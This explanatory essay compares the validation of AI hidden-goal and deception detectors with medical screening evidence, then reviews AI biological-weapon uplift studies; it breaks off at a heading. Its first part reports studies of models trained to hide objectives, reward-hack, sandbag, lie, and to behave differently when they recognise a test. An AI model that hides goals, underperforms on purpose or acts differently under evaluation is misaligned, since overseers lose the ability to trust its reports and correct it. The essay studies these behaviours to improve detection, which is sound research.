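In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a concealed objective that involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Like a study of four doctors examining one patient, the exercise cannot show how often such teams would succeed with other models. It also included no normal model, so it cannot show how often they would report an objective that did not exist.

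Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 56 altered models that had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts.

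Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites similar work that found that results from altered models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A single figure for a test's sensitivity therefore means little unless the study also specifies the recipe.

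All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the study measured sensitivity but not specificity. An agent that must make ten guesses about every model would also make ten about a harmless one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed how capable they were, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified only one of the five correctly and labelled every harmless model as sandbagging. After a further round in which it could also retrain the models, it classified two correctly, while tossing a coin would typically get two or three right. Five models are too few to estimate accuracy, but a study without harmless models would have missed these false positives.

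A stricter comparison uses harmless models that researchers have also retrained. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) pairs each altered model with a control trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. A method that detects only retraining would raise a false alarm on the control.

### Reading deception from internal activity

A probe is a small statistical classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer as deceptive. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2%.

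The false-positive rate needs to be measured as carefully. When Cooney and colleagues tested this kind of probe, they set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to routine requests. Routine requests are the equivalent of healthy volunteers in a Phase I study, and harder cases can look suspicious without being deceptive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 73.2% of them. About 7% of flagged answers would be deceptive if the false-positive rate were 1%, but only about 1.4% if it were 5%.

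The Apollo result concerned models that researchers had prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to conceal something, and compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (0.5 is no better than guessing). Three detectors, which relied on internal activity or on the probabilities of the model's answers, scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to conceal. The fourth, an AI judge that read the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so the judge's test was not independent of the reference standard.

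Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results with newer probes in *Telling FIBS*. They trained the probes on up to 152,980 transcripts and tested them on eight altered models, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues' project. The same denial of a goal could be true from one model and false from another, so its wording alone did not show whether it was true. The area under the ROC curve was 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, but only 0.63 to 0.83 for the other three.

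These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it had not flagged, which removed many unclear cases. A much simpler measure, based on how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had been truthful, did about as well (a median of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

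### What the alteration proves

Researchers know how they trained an altered model, but not exactly what it learned. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model "believes" the opposite. A model trained to call the sky green might still represent it as blue, might now represent it as green, or might only have learned to produce the word "green". They surveyed seven families of earlier altered models and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

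Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such trained responses to an opossum playing dead. It deceives predators by instinct, without a plan to change what they believe. A detector that works on such reflexes may not work on a model that deceives to achieve a goal, the case that worries developers most.

The weakest result in *Telling FIBS*, 0.63, came from a model trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label may be wrong, because the model may not have represented itself as having the goal when they asked about it. When they showed the model an example of the behaviour, the figure rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but if researchers question the reference standard only when their test fails, they will overestimate the test's accuracy.

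Another of their models promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users of the free service. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%, a likelihood ratio of 47. With free users, it caught 2% at the same false-positive rate, a ratio of 1, so an auditor who examined the model only as a free user would have learned nothing from the probe. The sign of appendicitis that was informative in primary care but useless on surgical wards followed the same pattern.

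### What Phase III would need

In a Phase III study, researchers would test ordinary frontier models before anyone knew whether the models had hidden goals. They would record each result at once and follow up every model, whatever its result. People who had not seen the results would later determine whether each model had hidden goals, and the researchers would compare those findings with the test results. Smith and colleagues argue that this last step is currently impossible for strategic deception, because nobody has examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

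Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest. They studied some models developed in China that give false answers to politically sensitive questions and that nobody had altered for research. They used 90 such questions and had an American AI model judge the answers. For all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an area under the curve of at least 0.98. But the study left out every answer that the judge rated between clearly false and fully truthful, much as the Belgian BNP study compared severe cases with healthy people. It also classified single answers from models already known to give false ones, whereas a Phase III study would have to classify the models themselves.

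Confirmed incidents could serve as the later finding. If a model deceives its users or breaks out of a restricted environment, investigators can study what it did, but they may not be able to tell why. Smith and colleagues point out that apparent deception has even more possible explanations in ordinary use than in an experiment. The model might have copied a pattern from its training or misunderstood the task. Investigators would probably also look harder at a model that had tested positive, which would make the test seem more accurate than it is.

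Observing models in use for a long time could identify those without hidden goals, but a clean record is weak evidence if a hidden goal would rarely affect behaviour. If the goal shows in one conversation in a million, observers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance that it shows at least once, and they must then recognise it. A model that acts on its goal only when it has a good opportunity could have a clean record until one arises.

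Researchers could also use the model's written reasoning to identify deception. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, which need to reason in words to carry out complicated deception. It may fail for later models, because any deception they didn't put into words would count as honesty. Better methods of reading internal activity might detect that deception, but researchers would first need the same missing examples to validate those methods.

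### Models that recognise a test

A patient's blood contains the same amount of BNP whether or not the patient knows what the laboratory is measuring. AI models, however, can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently in the two situations. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as:

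evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use

In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer accepts a rate of up to 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in ordinary use, which is unsafe by the developer's standard. More test runs would give a more precise estimate of the 5% rate but would not reveal the higher rate in ordinary use.

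In experiments summarised by Vishwarupe and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained models not to act covertly, and covert behaviour became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

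Apollo Research searched the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 to estimate how often the model recognised tests. Anthropic reports rates for later models in its system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which.

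| Model | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Runs with reasoning about being in a test | Up to one-third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated awareness, earlier and later in training | 20%, rising to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Transcripts with stated awareness in one alignment test | About 9% |
| 12 models | Area under the ROC curve when asked directly | 0.76 to 0.89 |

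The rates for Opus 4.7 (9%) and Sonnet 4.5 may come from different tests, so they do not show that the problem has shrunk. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In a separate study, Anthropic examined internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound, because a model that can tell tests from real use when asked may not consider the question unprompted.

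Models' ability to recognise tests is better established than the effect of that recognition on their behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. A high rate of recognition therefore does not by itself invalidate a test. This finding can be consistent with the OpenAI and Apollo result if the effect varies between models and kinds of behaviour.

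*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. A Phase III study would have to count such a case as an unclear result, just as a BNP study should count patients with intermediate levels.

More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which developers probably do not yet use models, so the task alone could give a model good reason to suspect a test. Altered models do not fully reproduce this difficulty, because researchers have to confirm that an alteration worked and so generally study models whose hidden behaviour does appear under examination.

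### The case for altered models

Researchers who rely on altered models know most of these objections. Cooney and colleagues reply that no real examples of highly capable models with dangerous hidden goals are available, so evaluators have to extrapolate from something else. In this view, the best available method is for one team to build the hardest cases it can while another tries to detect them. Researchers can repeat these exercises, vary the difficulty and discard tools that fail, without waiting for a real model to cause harm.

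How strong a lie detector's signal must be depends on what a developer wants to conclude. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly be useful as one of several auditing tools, for which a moderate signal is enough. They consider current methods far from able to support a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe it has this goal".

Suppose a developer puts the probability of a hidden goal at 10% and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test has the 51.3% sensitivity that *AuditBench* found for the easiest models, a negative result lowers the probability to 5.1%. If it has the 22.2% found for the hardest, the probability falls only to 8.0%. Nobody knows which group a real case would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow retraining leaves traces that make altered models easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues warn that models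 deliberately trained to show a behaviour may be harder to detect than models that develop it by accident.

Results from altered models are therefore good evidence for choosing between tests but weak evidence that a particular model is safe. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors developed on simple cases may work on strategic deception. But they argue that a developer needs evidence of this before taking a major step, such as pausing a release because a detector gave a positive result.

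### What Phase IV would compare

A Phase IV study would measure whether giving developers the results of a hidden-goal test changes how much harm people suffer. Researchers could follow the design of the Canadian BNP trial by testing every model but showing decision-makers the results for only a random half. They would then count serious incidents in both groups and measure the cost of delays and false alarms.

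There are too few frontier models for a study comparing releases with and without the test result. If 5% of releases led to serious harm without the result and 1% with it, the study would need about 280 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Withholding a positive result from a developer about to release the model would also be hard to justify.

A trial of monitoring would be more practical. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend using probes to monitor potentially risky models in use. A company could randomly assign its AI agents' tasks to monitoring with or without a probe. With many thousands of tasks in each group, researchers could measure whether the probe reduced damage, how often it interrupted harmless work and what it cost. But the trial would cover only models already released, so a developer would still have no such evidence when deciding whether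 to release one.

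## Hepatitis C screening and benefit inferred from linked studies

When researchers can't run a Phase IV trial, they can estimate a test's benefit by combining separate studies of accuracy, decisions and treatment. They call this linked evidence, and the case for screening Americans for hepatitis C is based on it.

Hepatitis C is a viral infection that can damage the liver for decades before it causes symptoms. Some people develop cirrhosis (severe scarring), liver failure or liver cancer. A first blood test checks for antibodies, which show that a person has had the virus at some time, and a second checks for the virus itself. About 4.1 million Americans have the antibodies and 2.4 million of them still have the virus, according to the USPSTF's *Hepatitis C Virus Infection in Adolescents and Adults* (2020).

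The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel of medical experts that grades preventive care for people without symptoms. In 2013 it recommended hepatitis C screening for adults born between 1945 and 1965 and others at high risk. In 2020 it extended this to everyone aged 18 to 79. Both recommendations have grade B, which requires most insurers to cover screening in full. But Chou, Dana and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the 2020 decision in *Screening for Hepatitis C Virus Infection in Adolescents and Adults* and found no study that compared screened people with unscreened people.

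Such a trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that screening 10,000 adults prevents about three deaths, and that 8% of adults die of any cause during the trial. Researchers would need about 13 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they counted only deaths from liver disease, and screening reduced these from 10 to 7 per 10,000, they would still need about 150,000 in each group.

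### A question for every link

The USPSTF plans its reviews with an analytic framework, a diagram in which arrows join people, tests, treatments and outcomes. Most arrows carry a numbered research question. Without its branches for pregnancy, the hepatitis C framework is a chain:

screening → detection → treatment → viral cure → fewer deaths

Other arrows lead from screening and from treatment to their harms. A long arrow runs directly from screening to health and represents the missing trial. Good evidence for that arrow would make most of the others unnecessary.

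The USPSTF's research plan, *Hepatitis C Virus Infection in Adolescents and Adults* (2017), accepts different kinds of study for different links. It requires a comparison group in studies of the effects of screening, but not in trials of viral cure, which means that the virus remains undetectable about 12 weeks after treatment ends. This is reasonable because chronic infection rarely clears by itself. In a placebo-controlled trial, 99% of treated patients and none of those given a placebo were free of the virus. For the link from cure to survival, the plan accepts cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to be cured.

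| Link | Evidence in the 2020 review | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Screening to health, directly | No study | Unknown |
| Screening to detection | Earlier reviews of accuracy, and one study of whom to screen | Tests highly accurate |
| Detection to treatment | No question in the framework | Unknown |
| Treatment to viral cure | 49 studies, 10,181 patients | Cure rates of 95.5% to 98.9%, depending on the strain |
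| Viral cure to fewer deaths | 13 cohort studies, 36,986 patients | Death rate 60% lower after cure |
| Harms of screening | No controlled study | Possible psychological and social harm |
| Harms of treatment | 44 studies, about 8,000 patients | Serious adverse events in 1.9% |

The biggest change between 2013 and 2020 was in treatment. The earlier recommendation relied on treatments containing interferon, which took 24 to 48 weeks and cured 68% to 78% of patients. The newer direct-acting antivirals are pills that patients take for 8 to 12 weeks, and they have fewer side effects. The infection had also spread among younger people who inject drugs, whom screening by year of birth would miss.

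The evidence on whom to screen did not clearly favour screening everyone. The review by Chou and colleagues includes a study of 5,917 people in a national survey, which compared two strategies assuming that doctors apply them perfectly. Screening people with known risk factors would find 82% of infections, with one infection for every 15 people tested. Screening by year of birth would find 76%, with one for every 29. But doctors can screen by risk only if patients tell them about past drug use, and many may prefer not to. No study in the review measured the yield of screening all adults.

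The framework also has no question about how many people who test positive receive treatment. This step corresponds to Fryback and Thornbury's Level 4, and it may be a weak link. The USPSTF's 2020 statement notes that some health systems screen and treat many of their patients, but that community health centres nationally had screened only 8.3%. The models the USPSTF consulted had to use an assumed rate of treatment after a positive result.

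### Multiplying the links

In an invented example, doctors screen 10,000 adults, of whom 100 have the virus. Screening detects 98 of them, doctors treat 59, and the drugs cure 56. If one cure in twenty prevents a death during the period studied, screening prevents about three deaths. As a formula:

deaths prevented = N × p × d × t × c × m

N is the number of people screened, and p is the share who have the virus (1%). Screening detects a share d of infections (98%), doctors treat a share t of the people detected (60%), and the drugs cure a share c of those treated (95%). Each cure prevents m deaths on average (0.05). Without rounding the intermediate steps, the result is 2.8 deaths prevented.

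Halving the value of any one link halves the number of deaths prevented. If doctors treated 30% of the people detected instead of 60%, screening would prevent 1.4 deaths. Improving a link that is already strong adds little. Raising the cure rate to 100% would prevent only 0.15 more deaths, while treating everyone detected would prevent 1.9 more.

The benefit of screening depends just as much on how many people are infected. In *CDC Recommendations for Hepatitis C Screening Among Adults* (Schillie, Wester and colleagues, 2020), the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends at least one test for every adult, except where fewer than 0.1% of people have the virus. In this example, screening 10,000 people where 0.1% are infected would prevent 0.28 deaths.

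Each link in the chain adds uncertainty, but some add more than others. Suppose the estimated share of people treated could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the estimated number of deaths prevented per cure by a factor of 2. If both errors went the same way, the number of deaths prevented could be as low as 0.9 or as high as 8.4. If these are 95% ranges for independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the combined range is 1.3 to 6.2. Learning the exact share treated would narrow that only to 1.4 to 5.6, while learning the exact number of deaths prevented per cure would narrow it to 1.9 to 4.2. Researchers can therefore reduce the overall uncertainty most by studying the most uncertain link.

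Multiplying averages can also mislead when the links depend on each other. Suppose that half of the infected people already have liver damage, and curing them prevents 8 deaths per 100 cures, while curing the other half prevents 2. The average is still 5. If doctors treat 30% of the first half and 90% of the second, the average share treated is still 60%, but screening prevents 2.0 deaths instead of 2.8. This difference is easy to miss when the links come from studies of different people.

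The USPSTF had to weigh the harms against the deaths prevented. At the rates Chou and colleagues report, about 43 of the 59 treated patients would have an adverse event, such as a headache, and about one would have a serious adverse event. Most of these events would probably happen without treatment. In trials with a placebo group, treatment caused about 8 extra adverse events per 100 patients and no detectable increase in serious ones. The harm of screening itself is less certain, because the only studies that suggested psychological and social effects were uncontrolled and of poor quality.

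### Does viral cure prevent deaths?

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed the new drugs and questioned the last link in the chain, whether viral cure was a proven stand-in for survival. Clearing the virus does patients little good if their liver damage continues, or if they would have died of something else.

Chou and colleagues agree that trials of the new drugs cannot show whether patients benefit. The trials they reviewed recorded deaths for only 12 to 36 weeks after treatment, and 17 of 3,848 patients died. Liver disease usually takes far longer to kill. Patients' quality of life improved after treatment, but by less than 3 points on a 100-point scale, and they knew they had taken the drug, which could have affected their ratings.

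The case for the link therefore depends on cohort studies that compare patients who were cured by treatment with treated patients who were not. Cured patients died at 40% of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.56). If cure causes the whole difference, the invented figure of one death prevented per twenty cures fits a group in which about 8% would die without a cure during the period studied.

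But cured patients may have been healthier to begin with. Suppose that being cured has no effect on survival, and that heavy drinkers die at five times the rate of other people. If half of the uncured patients drink heavily but only a tenth of the cured ones do, the cured patients will still die at 47% of the rate of the uncured. Statistical adjustment can remove such a bias only if researchers measure its cause. Chou and colleagues counted a study as fully adjusted if it allowed for age, sex, viral strain and the amount of liver scarring. They did not require adjustment for drinking, although individual studies may have adjusted for it.

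Several findings support a real effect of cure on deaths. Cure was associated with a much larger fall in deaths from liver disease (a hazard ratio of 0.11) than in deaths from all causes, as expected if the virus caused the damage, although heavy drinking could produce the same pattern because it also damages the liver. The difference in deaths was also larger in studies that followed patients for more than five years, which is consistent with a disease that progresses slowly. Randomised trials provide stronger evidence, and several found that interferon reduced liver cancer compared with no antiviral treatment, but Chou and colleagues excluded them because the patients already had cirrhosis or received a non-standard treatment.

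The new drugs cure over 95% of patients, which complicates the cohort comparison because the uncured are a small and probably unusual group. Only two of the 13 studies of deaths concerned these drugs. One, from the United States, found a hazard ratio of 0.57. The other, from Europe, had only 146 uncured patients, and its interval of 0.15 to 12.35 is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm.

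Comparing treated patients with untreated ones avoids that problem and is closer to what a screening programme changes. If 95% of treated patients are cured, and cure lowers the rate of liver cancer to 29% of what it was (the pooled figure in the review), treated patients should have about a third of the untreated rate. One cohort study found 7.5 cancers per 1,000 person-years among patients who took the new drugs, which was 69% of the 10.9 among untreated patients. Another study detected no difference in cancer and found a hazard ratio for death of 0.74, with an interval of 0.43 to 1.28.

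These results suggest, but do not establish, that comparing cured with uncured patients exaggerates the benefit. Doctors may have given the new drugs to the sickest patients first, which would make treatment look worse than it is, and some follow-up was short. Curing the infection probably prevents deaths, but how many is very uncertain.

### When accuracy is enough

Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) set out when researchers can infer a test's benefit from its accuracy. If a new test detects the same cases as the old one but is safer or gives fewer false positives, existing trials already show how treatment affects those patients, so researchers don't need to repeat the trials.

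But a more sensitive test finds additional cases that the treatment trials may not have included. Lord, Irwig and Simes argue that doctors should wait for a trial in these patients unless there is good reason to think the new test finds the same kind of disease, or that treatment works equally well across the range of cases.

CT angiography detects blood clots in the lung with more sensitivity than the older ventilation/perfusion scan, which compares the flow of air and blood through the lungs. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues use it as an example of a test that finds milder disease. Anti-clotting drugs can cause dangerous bleeding, so they might save patients with large clots but do more harm than good in patients whose clots only the newer scan can show. In *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, Rodger, Ramsay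 and Fergusson describe a testing strategy that found 4% more clots in the leg without improving any important clinical outcome.

Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011), in *Target practice*, therefore advise researchers to ask whether a test finds patients who will benefit from treatment, instead of whether it finds any disease at all. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* gives two conditions for this. The additional patients the test finds must be at high enough risk of serious illness to be worth treating, and treatment must reduce that risk by about the same proportion as in patients found by existing tests. If the evidence cannot support either condition, researchers need a randomised trial, perhaps one that follows the whole pathway from test to outcome. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* provides a framework for that pathway.

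Hepatitis C screening meets some of these conditions. The drugs cure people with and without cirrhosis at similar rates, and Chou and colleagues chose treatment studies in which at most 20% of patients had cirrhosis, so that the patients would resemble people found by screening. The link from cure to survival is less certain, because more than 10% of patients had cirrhosis in most of the 13 cohort studies, while many people found by screening have little liver damage.

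Even if cure reduces the death rate by the same 60% in everyone, the number of deaths it prevents depends on the patients' risk. Curing 100 people prevents about 5 deaths if their risk of dying during the period studied is 8%, but only 0.6 if it is 1%. Extending screening to adults as young as 18 added many people at low risk. Their benefit may come decades later, too late for any of these studies to measure, since average follow-up was at most ten years.

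### How formal systems rate a chain

Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee, which advises the government on what to fund, accepts this kind of linked evidence when no trial has followed patients from the test to their later health. Merlin and colleagues, who reviewed the practice in 2013, call it the "linked evidence approach".

Many guideline panels elsewhere use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. GRADE treats accuracy as a surrogate for the outcomes that matter to patients. A well-designed accuracy study can give high certainty about a test's sensitivity but much lower certainty about its benefit, because the evidence for benefit is indirect. Panels separately rate the evidence on accuracy, the direct effects of testing, the effects of treatment, and how reliably a result leads to that treatment. If the benefit depends on one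 of these and the evidence for it is weak, the overall rating can stay low even if the evidence for the others is strong.

Under GRADE, cohort studies of a treatment's effects usually start at low certainty. A panel may raise the rating if the effect is large, which can mean a relative risk below 0.5, and if differences between patients cannot plausibly explain it. The hazard ratio of 0.40 for deaths could raise the last link to moderate certainty, but a panel that found the heavy-drinker example plausible might leave it at low. The USPSTF, which has its own rating system, concluded with "moderate certainty" that screening has a substantial net benefit. That rating seems defensible for the claim that screening has a net benefit, but somewhat high for the claim that the benefit is substantial.

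The size of the benefit matters most at Level 6. In *Cost-effectiveness of Universal and Targeted Hepatitis C Virus Screening*, Tatar, Keeshin and colleagues (2020) estimated that screening all American adults would add 0.01 quality-adjusted life years on average, or about four days of good health, at a cost of $291,277 per quality-adjusted life year gained. They estimated that screening people who inject drugs would add about three months, at $45,465 per quality-adjusted life year. Benefits and costs both depend on how many infections screening finds, so a chain of linked studies can support a health benefit from screening everyone but a much stronger economic case for screening one group.

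### The recommendation since 2020

More people have had the test since the USPSTF widened its advice. According to the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), screening among pregnant women rose from 141 to 253 per 1,000 person-years, and among other women from 29 to 37. The AGA also credits increased detection for a fall in reported new infections in 2022, the first in over a decade. That fits the chain of evidence, since cured people no longer infect others, but the timing alone is weak evidence that detection caused the fall. Drug use may have changed in the same years, and wider testing tends at first to increase reported infections.

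The 2020 recommendation was still on the USPSTF's website in May 2026. By then the health secretary had removed the panel's chair and vice chair, half of its 16 seats were empty and it had not met for over a year (Luhby, 2026, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*). It met again in November with eight new members. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) lists cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression among the meeting's topics, but not hepatitis C, so the recommendation presumably still stands.

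At that meeting, three invited experts argued for expanding screening in other areas, citing the availability of effective tests and the importance of timely treatment. These are two links in a chain of evidence like the one for hepatitis C. But AcademyHealth points out that none of the presentations came with a systematic review. When panel members asked whether screening improves long-term health in people not already at elevated risk, the experts acknowledged that the evidence was limited.

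## From virology questions to weapons risk

Nobody can run a trial in which terrorists try to make a biological weapon with and without an AI model. Developers who want to know whether their models increase this risk therefore have to join separate studies, as the USPSTF did for hepatitis C screening. The chain looks like this:

written expertise → help with practical work → successful attack → deaths

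Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, should weaken the link between a model's written expertise and the practical help it gives. Much of the research measures uplift, which is how much more people can accomplish with a model's help than a similar group can without it.

### Written expertise

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in 2025, covers laboratory methods and failed experiments but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, 172 of which require images. To get a question right, a test-taker must select every true statement in a list and none of the false ones. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%.

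The strict marking helps explain this low average. Suppose each question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets all six right on only about 22% of questions. With 91% accuracy on each statement, the expert would get all six right on about 57% of questions.

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists in early 2025, according to METR (2026). Newer models do better. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of tests Anthropic ran under its safety framework, gives scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

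Anthropic had made the experts' average score on the VCT its threshold of concern. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had passed that threshold. The VCT helped to rule out danger while models scored below experts, much as a low BNP level helps to rule out heart failure. Now that all leading models score above the threshold, a high score no longer helps a developer tell which of them are dangerous.

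### Uplift on paper

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested whether its models could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 and significantly higher at 5 or more. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

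Anthropic's caution was reasonable because the groups were small. If its published margins of 13 percentage points are standard deviations, the 95% range for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the limit. If they are standard errors, the range is wider. The trial could suggest that a model was acceptable, but it could not have placed any model above the upper threshold of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4.

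Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the six other companies it covers.

Anthropic has since run a written trial with newer models. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 when Mythos Preview worked as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6.

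The largest on-screen study comes from researchers outside the AI developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets, including the VCT, with up to 13 hours for the most complex. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

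The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. A novice can do well on questions like these by copying the model's answer, so part of the measured uplift is the model's ability to answer written questions, which its own score already measures. Copying an answer is not enough in a laboratory, where someone still has to carry out the work.

### The laboratory trial

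Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment in 2024 with eight people and basic tasks. It found no uplift, but participants did surprisingly well even without AI. The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report its results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but nobody told them which methods to use. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

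Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that used low-risk materials to model building a virus from its genetic code. The main measure of success was completing all three. The table combines the result for the full sequence with the figures for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
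| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row represents five people without AI and four with it. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

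Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real benefit. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. A conventional trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But participants with AI got further through almost every task, which also suggests that AI helps.

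The three tasks were not independent, because the same people tended to succeed at several. About nine people in the internet group produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA, which only 18% of the whole group did. If the tasks had been independent, an uplift of 1.42 on each would have multiplied to 2.9 for the sequence. The pooled model gives an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

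The trial does not establish a meaningful uplift. It makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and tasks, but a doubling remains possible. Whether a doubling matters depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how close they would come without AI.

Participants' use of the models may explain part of the gap between results in the laboratory and on the written tests. The models often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image. More skilled users might have gained more, although people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells.

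The trial also tested models that are now old. Most participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026. The newer written trials cannot substitute for one, because in 2025 large gains on written tasks were accompanied by small and uncertain gains in the laboratory.

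### How results change experts' estimates

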